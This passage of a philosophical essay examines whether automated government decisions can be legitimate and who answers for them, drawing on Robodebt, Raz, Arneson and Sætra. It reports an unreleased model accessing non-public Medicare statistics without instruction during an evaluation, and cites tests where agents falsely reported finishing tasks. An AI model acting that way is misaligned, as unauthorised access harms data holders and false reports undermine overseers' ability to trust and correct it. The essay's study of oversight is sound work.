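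The most practical ground is that people are less likely to abuse power if they expect to answer for it. Sparrow points out that if nobody could identify those responsible for war crimes, nobody could prosecute them, with disastrous effects on how armies fight. But blame can deter only what people could have avoided. Punishing the director for an error that no reasonable precaution would have prevented might just make her successors refuse the job. An agency can also encourage care without finding a culprit, for example by paying for errors out of its own budget. An instrumentalist can accept this whole argument, since it justifies accountability by its results. If some other arrangement prevented abuse just as well, this ground would no longer support the premise.

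Another argument is that wronged people are owed a response. Sparrow says that if nobody accepts responsibility for killing our enemies, we treat them like vermin, and that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, answer that respect does not require an individual to be responsible for every death in war. They think what matters is whether the weapons redistribute risk fairly. In his later paper *Robots and respect*, Sparrow concedes that if a robot is only the means by which a commander kills, the charge of disrespect depends on an "essentially conventional" idea of what respect requires, though he thinks this is still enough to justify a ban.

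The benefits family can get what it is likely to want, including the missing money and an apology, without anyone being guilty. Goetze observes that we expect parents to apologise and put things right after a child misbehaves, even if they could not have prevented it. The director could apologise sincerely in the same way, so this ground supports answerability much better than blame.

The remaining reason is that rulers must not place themselves beyond challenge. Suppose a minister gives all her unpopular decisions to a program that nobody has the power to overrule. When people complain, she can truthfully say that she did not decide their cases. Even if the program made few mistakes and a fund compensated the people it harmed, the minister would still have prevented the public from contesting how the state uses its power.

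Having someone to blame would not necessarily solve this problem. Until 1947, people in Britain who were injured by a servant of the Crown could sue the servant personally, but in most cases they could not sue the Crown itself, so they had someone to blame but no way to hold the institution liable. Power is open to challenge only when somebody must hear the complaint and can change the decision, whether or not that person did anything wrong. The need for power to be open to challenge is the best of the three grounds for a condition of legitimacy, because it does not depend on how often rulers abuse their power. It will not persuade someone who sees no harm in unchallengeable power that is always used well.

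### When people decide and nobody is to blame

If a decision loses its authority whenever nobody is to blame for its faults, many human decisions are in trouble too.

A judge might convict an innocent man because an honest eyewitness mistook him for the robber, even though the police investigated properly, the defence lawyer tested the evidence, and the judge weighed it carefully. Twenty years later, a DNA test clears him. He has suffered a terrible injustice, but most people would say the prison's governor had the right to hold him until a court overturned the verdict. They would think differently if no court had the power to reopen the case after the test. The original judge does not have to be the one who answers for the mistake, and she may well have died. Many legal systems also protect judges from lawsuits over honest mistakes so that they can decide without fear.

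Juries are harder to fit into the accountable-person condition. Jurors in England give no reasons for their verdict, and they generally commit an offence if they later disclose their deliberations. If they convict the wrong person, it may be impossible to find out whether they were careless. So they cannot be blamed for the verdict or made to justify it.

In *Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights held that juries need not give reasons, but that the accused must be able to understand the verdict from the rest of the trial, such as the indictment and the judge's questions to the jury. A jury had convicted Taxquet of murdering a prominent politician. The court ruled against Belgium because the questions in his trial were too vague to show him which evidence had persuaded the jurors.

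A defender of human judgement can say that jurors have reasons and could state them if the law allowed it, whereas a program may have none. This difference matters if a decision-maker must be able to justify its decisions, but it does little for a convicted person, who hears no reasons in either case. Anyone who accepts jury verdicts therefore has to explain why similar safeguards could never make up for a program's failure to give reasons. Role reversal might be part of the explanation, but the lack of someone to blame cannot be.

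Old laws raise a different difficulty. Prosecutors in England still charge people under an assault statute from 1861, and everyone who voted for it is dead. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that the earth belongs to the living and that every law should expire after 19 years. Madison replied that people tacitly assent to the laws they leave in place. Whether or not silence amounts to assent, the statute's authority does not depend on being able to question the people who voted for it, because today's parliament can repeal it and today's ministers can be asked to defend keeping it.

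The benefits agency may likewise run a program whose engineers left years ago. This need not matter if current officials can change the program and are willing to defend it. If nobody understands what the program has learned, officials are in a worse position than parliament, whose members can at least read an old statute before deciding whether to keep it. But officials can still test the program, examine its effects and switch it off.

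These examples suggest that a decision can have authority when nobody can be blamed for it, even if someone must answer for it. They also suggest that the person who answers need not be the one who decided. In the robbery case, an appeal court reconsiders what a judge did. With the old statute, the current parliament takes over from the one that passed it, whose members are dead. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that when software acts with little supervision, the person who set its limits must answer for what it does, regardless of fault.

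The accountable-person condition is therefore more plausible if different people can deliberate about a decision, justify it and face its consequences. The condition then does not require an officer to decide each case, and the agency does not fail it merely because its program made a mistake nobody could have foreseen. The family may have to treat the decision to stop its payments as binding while it appeals, as it would with a judge's honest error. It has a much stronger objection if the agency admits that the program was wrong but says that nobody has the power to restore the payments.

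## Can an institution or a supervisor answer for decisions they did not make?

Suppose an inquiry into a family's stopped payments finds that an analyst set the program's margin of tolerance, a supplier wrote the code, a lawyer approved the letters, and the director signed a summary that left out the analyst's doubts. All of them contributed, but none decided to stop this family's payments. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) called this the problem of many hands. He argued that because so many officials contribute to what a government does, it is hard even in principle to identify who is morally responsible for the outcome.

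Thompson preferred to judge each official by what they contributed and what they knew or should have known, and he did not think it was enough of an excuse that somebody else would have done the same. He rejected two quicker solutions. The first is to hold whoever is at the top responsible for everything, which can be unfair to leaders but can also benefit them. President Kennedy's approval rating rose after he publicly took responsibility for the failed invasion of Cuba in 1961. Thompson worried that such gestures become a ritual that stops people from asking what everyone else did. The second is to blame the whole group, which treats the analyst who raised doubts the same as the person who deleted them.

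This is fair to officials but of limited use to the family, which would need an inquiry to find out whom to question. So governments have also tried to settle in advance who will answer for decisions.

### Ministers and the officials who act for them

British ministers answer to Parliament for what their departments do, although officials do nearly all the work. During the Second World War, an official at the Ministry of Works signed an order to requisition a food factory owned by a company called Carltona. The company objected that the minister had not considered the matter himself, but the Court of Appeal upheld the order in 1943. Lord Greene reasoned that no minister could personally attend to everything the law requires of ministers, so a responsible official's decision counts as the minister's own. A minister who gave important work to someone too junior to do it well would have to answer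 for that in Parliament.

The Carltona principle has limits. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court quashed Gerry Adams's convictions for trying to escape from detention in the 1970s. A junior minister had signed the order that detained him without trial, and the court held that the law required the Secretary of State to consider it personally.

A minister can answer for officials without taking the blame for what they did. In 1954 the Home Secretary, Sir David Maxwell Fyfe, told Parliament that a minister need not defend something an official did without his knowledge and against his wishes. But the minister must still give Parliament an account of what went wrong.

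Part of Lord Greene's reasoning in Carltona applies to software, since a minister who relies on a bad program can answer for having chosen it. But the Carltona principle only changes who the law treats as having made a decision. In Carltona, an official had considered whether to take the factory, and someone could have asked him why. If a program stops payments by itself, nobody has considered the case, so treating its output as the minister's decision would leave the minister with a decision that no official had reasoned about. When an official decides, the principle can satisfy even the case-by-case version of the accountable-person condition, though the official is not the person Parliament named. The minister can usually satisfy only the system version if software makes the decision.

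### Can an agency be responsible in its own right?

In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that an organisation can have its own aims and judgements, which need not match those of its members. Suppose a panel of three officials must decide whether a family should repay some benefits. The family owes money only if it was over the income limit and also failed to report a change. One official thinks both are true. Another thinks the family was over the limit but reported everything. The third thinks it failed to report a change but was never over the limit. A majority therefore believes the family was over the limit, and a majority believes it failed to report a change, but a majority also believes it owes nothing.

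The panel cannot adopt all three majority views without contradicting itself. If it has agreed to let the two findings settle the result, it will demand repayment even though only one member thinks it should. It would be odd to ask the other two to defend the demand as their own opinion, but the panel can defend it by citing its findings and procedure. Its members can also notice the contradiction, discuss it and change one of the findings. This gives some sense to the idea that an organisation can deliberate. The institutional version of the accountable-person condition needs that idea if it still requires deliberation.

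List and Pettit think an organisation is fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand and judge the options, and has enough control to choose between them. Their view matters most when it is hard to blame individuals. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. An official inquiry found carelessness at every level of the company. The company's trial for manslaughter nevertheless collapsed, because English law then required prosecutors to prove the guilt of an individual senior enough to represent the company. If the law can never hold the organisation itself responsible, people have an incentive to divide up their work so that no individual is seriously at fault.

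A benefits agency might not meet List and Pettit's conditions if nobody there reads complaints or knows how to change the program, because the agency then has little ability to judge or control what it is doing. Automation could therefore make an organisation less fit to answer for its decisions than it was when officers handled the files and talked to one another.

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) extended the argument. He argues that companies and some AI systems are nonhuman agents that pursue goals, so we should not assume that only humans can be responsible. He tentatively concludes that an AI system could qualify as a responsible moral agent under certain conditions. In high-stakes settings, he would let people use autonomous systems only if engineers have designed them to function as moral agents, somebody else has taken on liability for what they do, or both.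 The liability option is close to the institutional version. The other option would leave the family to dispute the decision with the program itself, and an old objection to corporate responsibility also applies to it.

One objection to blaming an organisation is that it cannot suffer. The eighteenth-century judge Edward Thurlow reputedly complained that corporations have no body to punish and no soul to condemn. The legal scholar Amy Sepinwall has argued more recently that it is inappropriate to blame something that cannot feel guilt. Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess reply that a company can acknowledge a wrong, make amends and change its ways, as guilt leads a person to do.

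The objection is serious for punishment, especially of public bodies. If a court fines the benefits agency, taxpayers pay the fine, and the agency may have less money for families. The objection is less serious for answerability, because explaining and correcting a decision does not obviously require pain. But an organisation does this through people. When a parliamentary committee questions the agency, an official has to reply. That official can be embarrassed, and her colleagues know they may be questioned next. A program that answered for itself would have no such colleagues, so treating it as a new kind of organisation leaves out much of what makes organisations answer for their decisions.

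### What would count as meaningful control?

A supervisor might have a better claim to answer for a program if she really controlled it. Campaigners in the debate about autonomous weapons demanded "meaningful human control", meaning more than a soldier pressing a button whenever a light comes on. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) gave the phrase a philosophical definition with two conditions, tracking and tracing.

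Tracking means the system responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, and would behave differently if those reasons changed. The legislature counts income because it wants to know how much money a family has to live on. A program that would count the pension of the mother's brother as hers no matter who owned the money does not track that reason. Tracing means at least one person who helped design or use the system understands what it can do and accepts that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

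Neither condition requires a person to approve each decision. An officer who approves each one without knowing how the program works may fail to meet either condition.

The definition doesn't specify whose reasons matter, or which ones. Baum and colleagues describe Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's distinction between reasons close to an action and more distant ones. A self-driving car may brake and merge perfectly but still fail to follow the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. Baum and colleagues also report Herman Veluwenkamp's argument that a system should track considerations that really count in favour of an action, whatever the people in charge want. This matters for the benefits agency because its program could very closely track the wishes of a minister who mainly wants to save money.

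### Setting the rules beforehand

Software agents that work for days at a time make distant reasons harder to protect. In a September 2026 proposal, Baum and colleagues consider an agent that drafts replies and arranges meetings for a research leader, handling dozens of messages an hour. She would have little reason to use the agent if she had to approve every message, but if she checked only monthly totals, she would discover harm too late. They recommend that she supervise mostly before and after the agent acts.

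She begins by writing a "normative agenda", which sets out the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, and the values it should consider when the rules do not settle a case. The agenda also lists the conditions under which the agent must stop and hand the matter to her, such as high stakes, an unfamiliar situation or too much uncertainty.

The agent then acts within those limits. Training may make it more likely to respect them, but engineers should also build barriers that don't depend on the agent's dispositions, such as blocking its access to certain tools.

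Afterwards she reviews many of the agent's actions together. In their example, the agent has a good reason for declining each meeting: either the slot is taken or the request came late. But over a week, most of the people it turned away were students, who tend to ask at short notice. She cares about supervising them but never thought to write that down. She can now revise the agenda and start the cycle again.

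This works only if she can express her reasons with their exceptions, she can read the records, and her revisions take effect quickly. If a high-risk system cannot meet these requirements, Baum and colleagues think people should put off using it. They doubt that current agents meet them, and cite tests in which some agents reported finishing tasks they had not finished.

The benefits agency could use the same cycle, with staff inspecting a sample of the stopped files each month. But a family that misses its rent in March gains little from a better agenda in April and would still need someone who could restore its payments, so inspection can't replace the review version, only add to it. The proposal also covers only a single human supervisor. It leaves for later work the case where the supervisor is itself an institution, which is the usual situation in government.

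### Answering without being at fault

Suppose the research leader wrote a sensible agenda and inspected the records carefully, but the agent still sent a confidential draft to the wrong person, and nobody could have foreseen this. Maximilian Kiener's theory of strict moral answerability implies that she must answer for it even though she did nothing wrong, as with strict liability. She owes the people affected an account of what happened, but they may not be entitled to blame her.

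The main objection comes from Shoemaker, who thinks a person is answerable for a harm only if she had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against causing it. If the harm was unforeseeable, she had no such opportunity at the time. Kiener replies that she had one earlier, when she could take precautions against that type of harm, since taking precautions is already a way of responding to those reasons. A lorry driver who hits a child through no fault of his own had the same earlier opportunity when he got his brakes checked, and most of us would think badly of him if he told the parents that the accident was no concern of his.

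The person who answers may justify what happened or excuse it, deny that the agent caused the harm, or argue that preventing it was not part of her role. If none of these replies is true, she can acknowledge the wrong and apologise. Baum and colleagues add that one party's responsibility does not reduce another's. If the agency wrote a poor agenda and the supplier's barriers also failed, each is fully answerable, and neither can refuse to answer the family by blaming the other.

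Strict answerability suits public institutions well, and it resembles what Maxwell Fyfe expected of ministers. Its weakness is that a director can learn to recite "we took every reasonable precaution" if that answer always suffices. The family benefits only if somebody can check whether the answer is true. The theory also does not settle who should pay for the damage.

Baum and colleagues acknowledge that their own proposal carries a similar risk. Written agendas, inspection records and lists of revisions can create an illusion of control, and an organisation may produce them to satisfy a regulator without changing anything the agent does. They think their requirements make such "oversight theatre" easier to recognise but do not prevent it. Recognising it requires an outsider who has access to the records and a reason to examine them.

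### Who answered for Robodebt?

Robodebt, the Australian scheme that averaged people's incomes, had senior supervisors at every level. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, examined what they did. Before the scheme, officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year in which tax and benefit records disagreed, according to the overview of the commission's findings in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). They read each file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked employers for details before deciding whether there was a debt.

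Under Robodebt, software compared the records, and people had to go online to explain any difference. If they did not reply or could not explain it, the software spread their income evenly over the period and calculated a debt, although the law based benefits on what people actually earned each fortnight. Suppose a woman earned 1,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year and properly claimed benefits for the other half, when she earned nothing. Averaging would give her an income of 500 dollars every fortnight, so she would seem to have hidden income in the 13 fortnights when she had none.

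The department planned to examine 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years. To save money, the officials who set up the system deliberately left their compliance division's telephone number off the letters. Only about 40 percent of people had made contact during the trials, so the department could have expected the software to raise debts against many people who had never replied. Sources differ on how many people the scheme affected. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports 1.73 billion dollars in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, while Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare* (2023) reports that 526,000 people received debt notices.

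The royal commission could identify who had made the important choices. Employees of the Department of Human Services conceived the scheme. Lawyers in another department, Social Services, had already warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015 Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, agreed to develop the idea, signing a document that noted the law would need to change. Within two weeks a draft proposal stated that no change was necessary. The version that Cabinet approved did not mention averaging, and falsely stated that officials would assess income the same way as before.

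On paper, the scheme satisfied the system version of the accountable-person condition, because a minister had signed, Cabinet had approved, and named officials ran the departments. But ministers could deflect responsibility by saying their officials had told them the scheme was lawful, and officials could do so by saying they were delivering savings that ministers wanted. The scheme also passed half of a test for meaningful control, since the software closely followed the government's wish to recover money, but it did not follow the law's purpose in paying benefits, which was to support people in the fortnights when they had little income.

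People could appeal, so the scheme also had something like oversight by review. Schneider (2023), in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, notes that tribunal members rejected income averaging in individual cases while the scheme carried on. Each successful appeal helped only the person who brought it. The royal commission later recommended that the tribunal's successor publish important first-instance decisions and that the department have a system for bringing them to its head's attention. Without such measures, a reviewer may correct errors for years without anyone having to answer for the rule that causes them.

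The consequences came slowly. The government stopped relying solely on averaged income in November 2019, and in 2020 it settled a class action and cancelled the debts. The settlement included $112 million in compensation, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay a further $475 million. In 2024, a separate public-service inquiry found that Renée Leon, who headed the Department of Human Services in the scheme's later years, had breached her duties 13 times, including by misrepresenting legal advice. She had left the department four years earlier. The royal commission had recommended changing the law to make clear that officials could investigate and discipline former agency heads.

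It had also referred six people, Morrison and five senior officials, to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), as Canberra Daily's *Revealed secret robodebt scandal report made public* reports. The NACC at first declined to investigate. An independent inspector then found that the NACC's commissioner had committed misconduct by not fully removing himself from that decision, according to The Conversation's *In failing to probe Robodebt, Australia’s anti-corruption body fell*. A new investigation began in April 2025.

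In March 2026 the NACC (2026) announced that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officials preparing the Cabinet submission in 2015, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The other four, including Morrison, had not engaged in corrupt conduct. The *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* explains that the NACC referred neither case to prosecutors because there was too little admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

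Both findings concern people who misled others about the scheme, and neither is a finding of guilt for the scheme itself. The royal commission made ministers and senior officials explain themselves in public, and the government cancelled the debts, so it would be a little too harsh to conclude that after ten years of inquiries no one had answered for hundreds of thousands of unlawful debts. But the case shows how much any forum depends on honest information. The Ombudsman was asking the right department about the scheme in 2017, more than two years before averaging stopped.

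### OpenAI before an Australian committee

In a more recent case, on 18 June 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model accessed non-public Medicare statistics through an Australian government website during an evaluation, without anyone ordering it to. OpenAI has said that the model did not reach personal health records. The case tests whether an organisation can answer for something its software did by itself, but not whether automated authority is legitimate, because the model made no decision that was presented as binding on anyone.

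OpenAI learnt of the breach in August and told the government on 10 September, by email to a publicly listed address. On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, flew to Sydney to appear before a parliamentary inquiry. He began with an apology, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. The chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to appear.

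Kwon admitted that the breach should not have happened and that OpenAI should have told the people affected much sooner. He said staff had wanted to establish the facts first. When committee members asked why the company had not gone straight to ministers, he said that people had treated the matter as technical and contacted their technical counterparts, which he conceded was "not good enough", according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. He promised that the company would report future incidents before it fully understood them, and supported a legal duty to disclose them.

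This looks like strict answerability. Kwon did not have to be at fault to give reasons, concede that some of them were poor and commit the company to doing better. The case also fits the institutional version, since he spoke for OpenAI and the committee did not need to establish which employee had made which mistake. On this view, Altman's absence matters less than it might seem, provided Kwon could find out what had happened and make promises the company would keep.

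Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports a more worrying admission by Kwon, who agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent its email. At the time of the hearing, the government was still considering whether the breach had broken Australian law and whether to make reporting compulsory. Until reporting is compulsory, a less forthcoming company could avoid answering for a breach at such a hearing by not disclosing it.

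### When a named person is only a formality

Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system that she barely controlled. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside, and such a person similarly protects the system and its makers. The officer who signs 3,000 stops a month could easily become one, because her signature will be on any wrongful stop that a newspaper reports.

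A director may be just as powerless. Suppose that on her first day in charge of the program, the supplier's contract forbids her to change the program's margin and nobody will tell her the error rate. She could read a statement to parliament, as a press officer could, but by Kiener's test it is hard to see what she would be answering for, because she never had an opportunity to take precautions. Her position would be very different if she could order tests, suspend the program and renegotiate the contract, because what she can find out and change now matters more than whether she was there when the program was chosen.

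Power inside the organisation is still not enough, since the senior officials behind Robodebt had plenty of it. Somebody outside must be able to question those in charge and check their answers against the records. Directors have a good reason to read an analyst's original doubts if they know an auditor will read them later.

If the agency meets these requirements, rules set in advance can satisfy the system version, and an organisation that sends a well-informed representative can satisfy the institutional one. Escalation conditions go further by sending some cases to a human decision-maker, but they do not help a family whose case the program classified as routine. That family still needs the review version, and the agency must tell the director when many families win on review for the same reason.

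## Can good results alone give a right to rule?

Reviewers, auditors and well-informed directors cost money, and they sometimes make decisions worse. Suppose the benefits agency's program, running on its own, wrongly stops 60 families' payments a month, while officers deciding the same 3,000 cases would wrongly stop 150. If the agency keeps the officers because it thinks people should make the decisions, 90 more families a month lose money they were due, and none of them agreed to lose it for that principle. An instrumentalist thinks no feature of the procedure could justify their loss unless it did more good elsewhere.

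Many of the procedures people value are justified by their results. A hearing lets the mother explain that the pension in her account belongs to her brother, and an appeal catches an officer's mistake. If hearings stopped catching mistakes and only delayed payments, the agency would struggle to justify them to a family waiting for its money. An instrumentalist also doesn't have to care only about totals. She can give extra weight to errors that hurt the poorest families, and count the fear and humiliation of dealing with a hostile office as bad results in themselves.

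### Raz's service conception

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed an influential account of authority based on what obedience achieves. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz (2006) returns to the question of what could justify subjecting one's will to someone else's. His answer, the service conception, is that authorities exist to help people do what they already have reason to do. The theory concerns directives, so it applies most directly to a letter telling the family to repay three months of benefits.

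The normal justification thesis holds that the usual way to show that someone has authority over you is to show that you would better follow the reasons that apply to you by obeying them than by judging for yourself. Some of these reasons are unselfish. The family, for example, has a reason to return money meant for poorer households, even though keeping it would be more convenient. If the program calculates debts more reliably than families do, most families will come closer to paying what they owe by trusting the letter than by trusting their own sums.

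This test can give different answers for different people. Raz thought a government might lack authority over an expert pharmacologist on drug safety, because she knows more than its officials. The mother knows whose pension reaches her account, so on that question she would do worse by deferring to the program. But other families will wrongly believe they are exceptions too, and the agency needs a way to tell the real exceptions from the mistaken ones.

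The dependence thesis requires an authority to base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people it directs. The letter meets this requirement if the program compared the family's income with the legal limit. It fails if the agency made the program stricter because the ministry had promised savings by June, since that promise gives the family no reason to repay money it does not owe.

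According to the pre-emption thesis, an authority's decision replaces the reasons it depends on. Himma's *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right* quotes Raz as writing that such a decision is "not just another reason to be added to the others". The family should not split the difference between the letter's figure and its own, as it might with a friend's advice, because that would bring back some of the errors the program was meant to avoid.

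This still allows people to notice when something has gone wrong. Raz distinguishes clear mistakes from large ones. A long sum may be out by thousands without anyone noticing until they redo it, but if exactly one of the numbers includes a fraction and the total is a whole number, the mistake is obvious at a glance. A demand that the family repay benefits it never received would also be a clear mistake, and the family could reject it without redoing the program's work.

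The independence condition limits authority to matters where getting the right answer is more important than deciding for oneself, such as how much the family owes. The mother's choice between caring for her brother at home and taking a full-time job probably isn't one of them, so a program would lack the authority to order her back to work, even if its advice was excellent.

None of these four clauses requires a human official, an election or a hearing. A program that met them all could apparently bind the family, or at least the agency could bind the family by using the program.

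Himma's title sums up an obvious objection, that being smarter than someone does not give you a right to tell them what to do. A financial adviser may know how much you should save for retirement, and you might do much better by treating her advice as an order. You would be foolish to ignore her, but you would not wrong her. Raz can reply that people have an interest in managing their own money, so the independence condition may rule out her authority. That reply is less convincing when the money belongs to other people. An accountant who understood the benefits rules better than anyone at the agency would still have no right to demand repayment.

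Raz's better answer is that authority over a whole society depends on the power to coordinate it. Families would gain nothing by following an accountant whose figures the agency ignored. But if she took over the agency by force and ran it better, this answer would no longer exclude her. *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* argues that the normal justification thesis therefore fails to capture when a democratic authority is legitimate. Marmor, in *Authority, Equality and Democracy*, holds that a practical authority's legitimacy also depends on fairness, which in politics requires an equal distribution of power. In his 2006 article, Raz considers whether political authority needs a special bond between government and governed, created by consent or by belonging to the same community. The service conception includes no such bond, and he grants that many people find this conception too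 thin.

### Must a directive be somebody's view?

Raz does place one further condition on authority, which seems to require a person's involvement. In a 1985 article he argued that nobody can claim authority for a directive unless it expresses, or at least purports to express, someone's view of what its subjects ought to do. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2013) calls this the "agency condition". Raz thinks an authority can mediate between people and the reasons that apply to them only by forming a judgement about those reasons and passing it on. People must also be able to tell what the directive requires without going back to the reasons it replaces. "Repay 900 by 1 June" meets this second requirement, but "repay whatever is fair" does not, because the family would still have to work out what is fair.

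It can be unclear whose view an automated letter expresses. *On Raz's Claim that an Authoritative Directive Must be Someone's View* (Leiter, 2010) discusses a similar puzzle about courts. Some legal systems treat a rule as law partly because it is morally sound, and Raz objected that such a rule might express nobody's view. One of Leiter's students pointed out that the officials who apply the moral test do have a view, namely that they ought to decide legal validity this way. Leiter agreed, but answered that a particular rule that passes their test may still express no one's view about what people should do.

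The director of payments is in the same position as those officials. She believes families should follow the program's results, but she has no view about this family, whose name she has never heard.

How much this matters depends on the program. If it subtracts a published limit from a family's income, the director's general view already commits her to each result, including those she has never thought about. If the program has learned its own rule from past cases, she is committed only to "whoever it picks should repay", and she might reject the demand as soon as she heard about the brother's pension. It would then be false to call the demand her view, unless she or a reviewer was willing to look at the case and adopt or withdraw the demand.

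The "someone" might be the program itself or the agency. *The Nature of Authority* argues that only personal, rationally competent beings can issue authoritative directives, which would exclude any program that is not a person. A language model can state what the family ought to do and give an argument for it, but philosophers disagree over whether such a statement expresses a view. The agency might hold the view as an organisation, just as List and Pettit's panel could demand repayment although most of its members disagreed.

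This requirement supports the accountable-person condition less than it appears to. Raz intended it as a condition for claiming authority, whether or not the claim is justified, and a letter that begins "We have decided" probably meets it. A dictator's orders also meet it, because they express someone's view, even though he is accountable to nobody.

### Arneson on experts who have no right to rule

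Richard Arneson denies that anyone is entitled to power independently of its results. In *Reconsidering Nondemocratic Political Regimes* (2019), he calls any political regime a tool. He says people should choose, from the regimes they could actually establish, the one that would have the best consequences, judged impartially. His test is how well things go for everyone, whereas Raz's is how well each person follows her own reasons.

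Arneson imagines five strangers high on a mountain so steep that they must rope themselves together. Three are experienced mountaineers and two know nothing about climbing. The beginners ask for an equal vote on the route, since a mistake would affect them as much as anyone. The mountaineers refuse and, being stronger, impose their own decisions. Arneson sides with the mountaineers. He thinks nobody has a moral right to take part in a decision if doing so makes it worse and imposes serious, avoidable harm on others. He is not claiming that the experts may overrule the beginners for the beginners' own good, and he would let the beginners untie themselves and leave if this put nobody else at risk.

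To check that his conclusion doesn't depend on the emergency, he changes the story so that the slope is gentler and the descent lasts a lifetime. He still sees no right to vote. He concedes that having a boss at close quarters for years may be objectionable, but he doubts that this applies to politics. He says that legislators who pass laws he dislikes don't make him feel bullied, mainly because he never meets them.

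The example is persuasive partly because the five people are roped together, so a bad decision by the three experts would kill the experts too. All five also want to reach the bottom alive, and they can tell who has climbed before. In politics, citizens often disagree about goals, and the people who design a benefits program do not lose their own rent money when it fails.

Even if the mountaineers may take charge, it does not obviously follow that the beginners have a duty to obey them. Arneson argues for such a duty with another example. A boat full of refugees sinks near a crowded beach, and everyone who can help without unreasonable sacrifice must do so. Only a few trained lifeguards know how to organise a rescue, so the duty to save the refugees becomes a duty to follow the lifeguards' orders. He applies the same reasoning to government. Life without one is dangerous, particularly for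 the vulnerable, so people must support a government that works, even an undemocratic one if no other kind could work. A family's duty to comply with the benefits agency could rest on similar grounds, since the fund can reach those who need it only if people follow its rules.

Arneson also argues that even if some people know more about politics than others, this alone doesn't entitle them to rule. He thinks competence matters only so far as giving power to competent people improves the outcome. Experts might write better laws and still produce a worse society, for instance if people who cannot vote stop caring about the common good.

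He also supports democracy, because he thinks it tends to produce the best results under a wide range of modern conditions. Part of his reason is that nobody knows how to test for moral competence. An exam can identify people who know a lot of economics, but they could use that knowledge for bad ends as easily as good ones. Even with a test that worked, he would support giving more power to those who passed only if this led to better results overall.

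### Sætra's magical decision box

Arneson's experts are all human. Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, considers what would change if the expert were a machine.

Sætra imagines a society that finds a box of unknown origin. People give it goals and constraints, and it returns policies. Rigorous tests show that it does much better than human experts, and nobody has found a major error, but nobody can work out how it reasons. Sætra thinks the society should use it.

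His argument has three premises. The first is that people should judge policies by their society's fundamental values, and that finding those values is the first task of politics. The second is that they should then carry out whichever policies are best by that standard. The third is that artificial intelligence is better than people at finding and enacting such policies in some areas of science, engineering and economics. He accepts that the third premise was not yet true of the systems of his day and says readers can treat the paper as "null and void" until it is.

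Sætra tests the argument against five objections. To the objection that people need politics in order to flourish, he replies that few people take much part in it now, and that debates about basic values might be easier to join than debates about tax schedules. He answers the worry about legitimacy in a similar way, saying that everyone could help to set the goals. To the objection that machines should not make decisions that affect human welfare, he replies that we would then have to give up driverless cars and even assisted braking. On opacity, he points out that politicians already rely on experts whose reasoning they cannot follow, and can judge those experts by their results. On accountability, he suggests making the machines' producers legally responsible or setting up a human council to control the machines.

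Some of these replies are too quick. He words the objection about legitimacy as a prediction that people will not deem a government legitimate if they have no part in it. Because that prediction is only about acceptance, a government could answer the objection with good publicity. The comparison with braking leaves out the difference between a machine that helps a driver stop and one that tells citizens what they owe.

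The division between values and policy is a deeper problem. Suppose the agency could cut wrongful stops from 60 a month to 20 by letting more overpayments through. "Support poor families and protect the fund" is a good statement of values, but it does not determine how many overpayments to accept to prevent one family from missing rent. If the human council decides every such question, it will do much of a parliament's work, but if it leaves them to the program, the program will be choosing between values. Sætra acknowledges that technical questions are political too, and he wants people to keep control of society's direction, but he does not say how detailed their decisions should be.

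Sætra's conclusion is more cautious than his title suggests. He requires backup systems, continued monitoring for bias and other unintended effects, and a way for people to intervene when conditions change, as they did when the Covid-19 pandemic disrupted programs trained on normal behaviour. He adds that putting a human-made system in power partly means putting its makers in power, which would not be true of the mysterious box. A society that met these conditions would have people who answered for the system, so Sætra is defending the delegation of a great deal to machines, but not rule by results alone.

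Volkov argued in 2025 that standards designed for human rulers apply with less force to algorithms. This helps Sætra somewhat against critics who call algorithmic rule illegitimate, but it does not supply the premise Sætra's argument is missing, that finding the best policy entitles anyone to impose it. According to a University of Oslo page on Sætra's work, the lesson of the thought experiment is instead that people who value human involvement in politics may need stronger arguments for it.

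### Estlund: "what makes you boss?"

David Estlund had already made one such argument, against rule by human experts. In Danaher's account, the case Estlund wants to defeat starts from the claim that some political outcomes are better than others, whatever procedure produces them, and that we should judge procedures by their outcomes. It adds that in any society some people know better than others which outcomes are better, and concludes that procedures are more likely to be legitimate if those people hold all or most of the power. The experts need not be a permanent class. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen points out that a group might know best about one decision for a short time, or only when its members work together.

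In *Democratic Authority* (2008), Estlund grants that politics has right answers and that some people are better at finding them, but he denies that this gives them authority. His reply to the expert is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He calls the assumption that expertise brings authority the "expert/boss fallacy."

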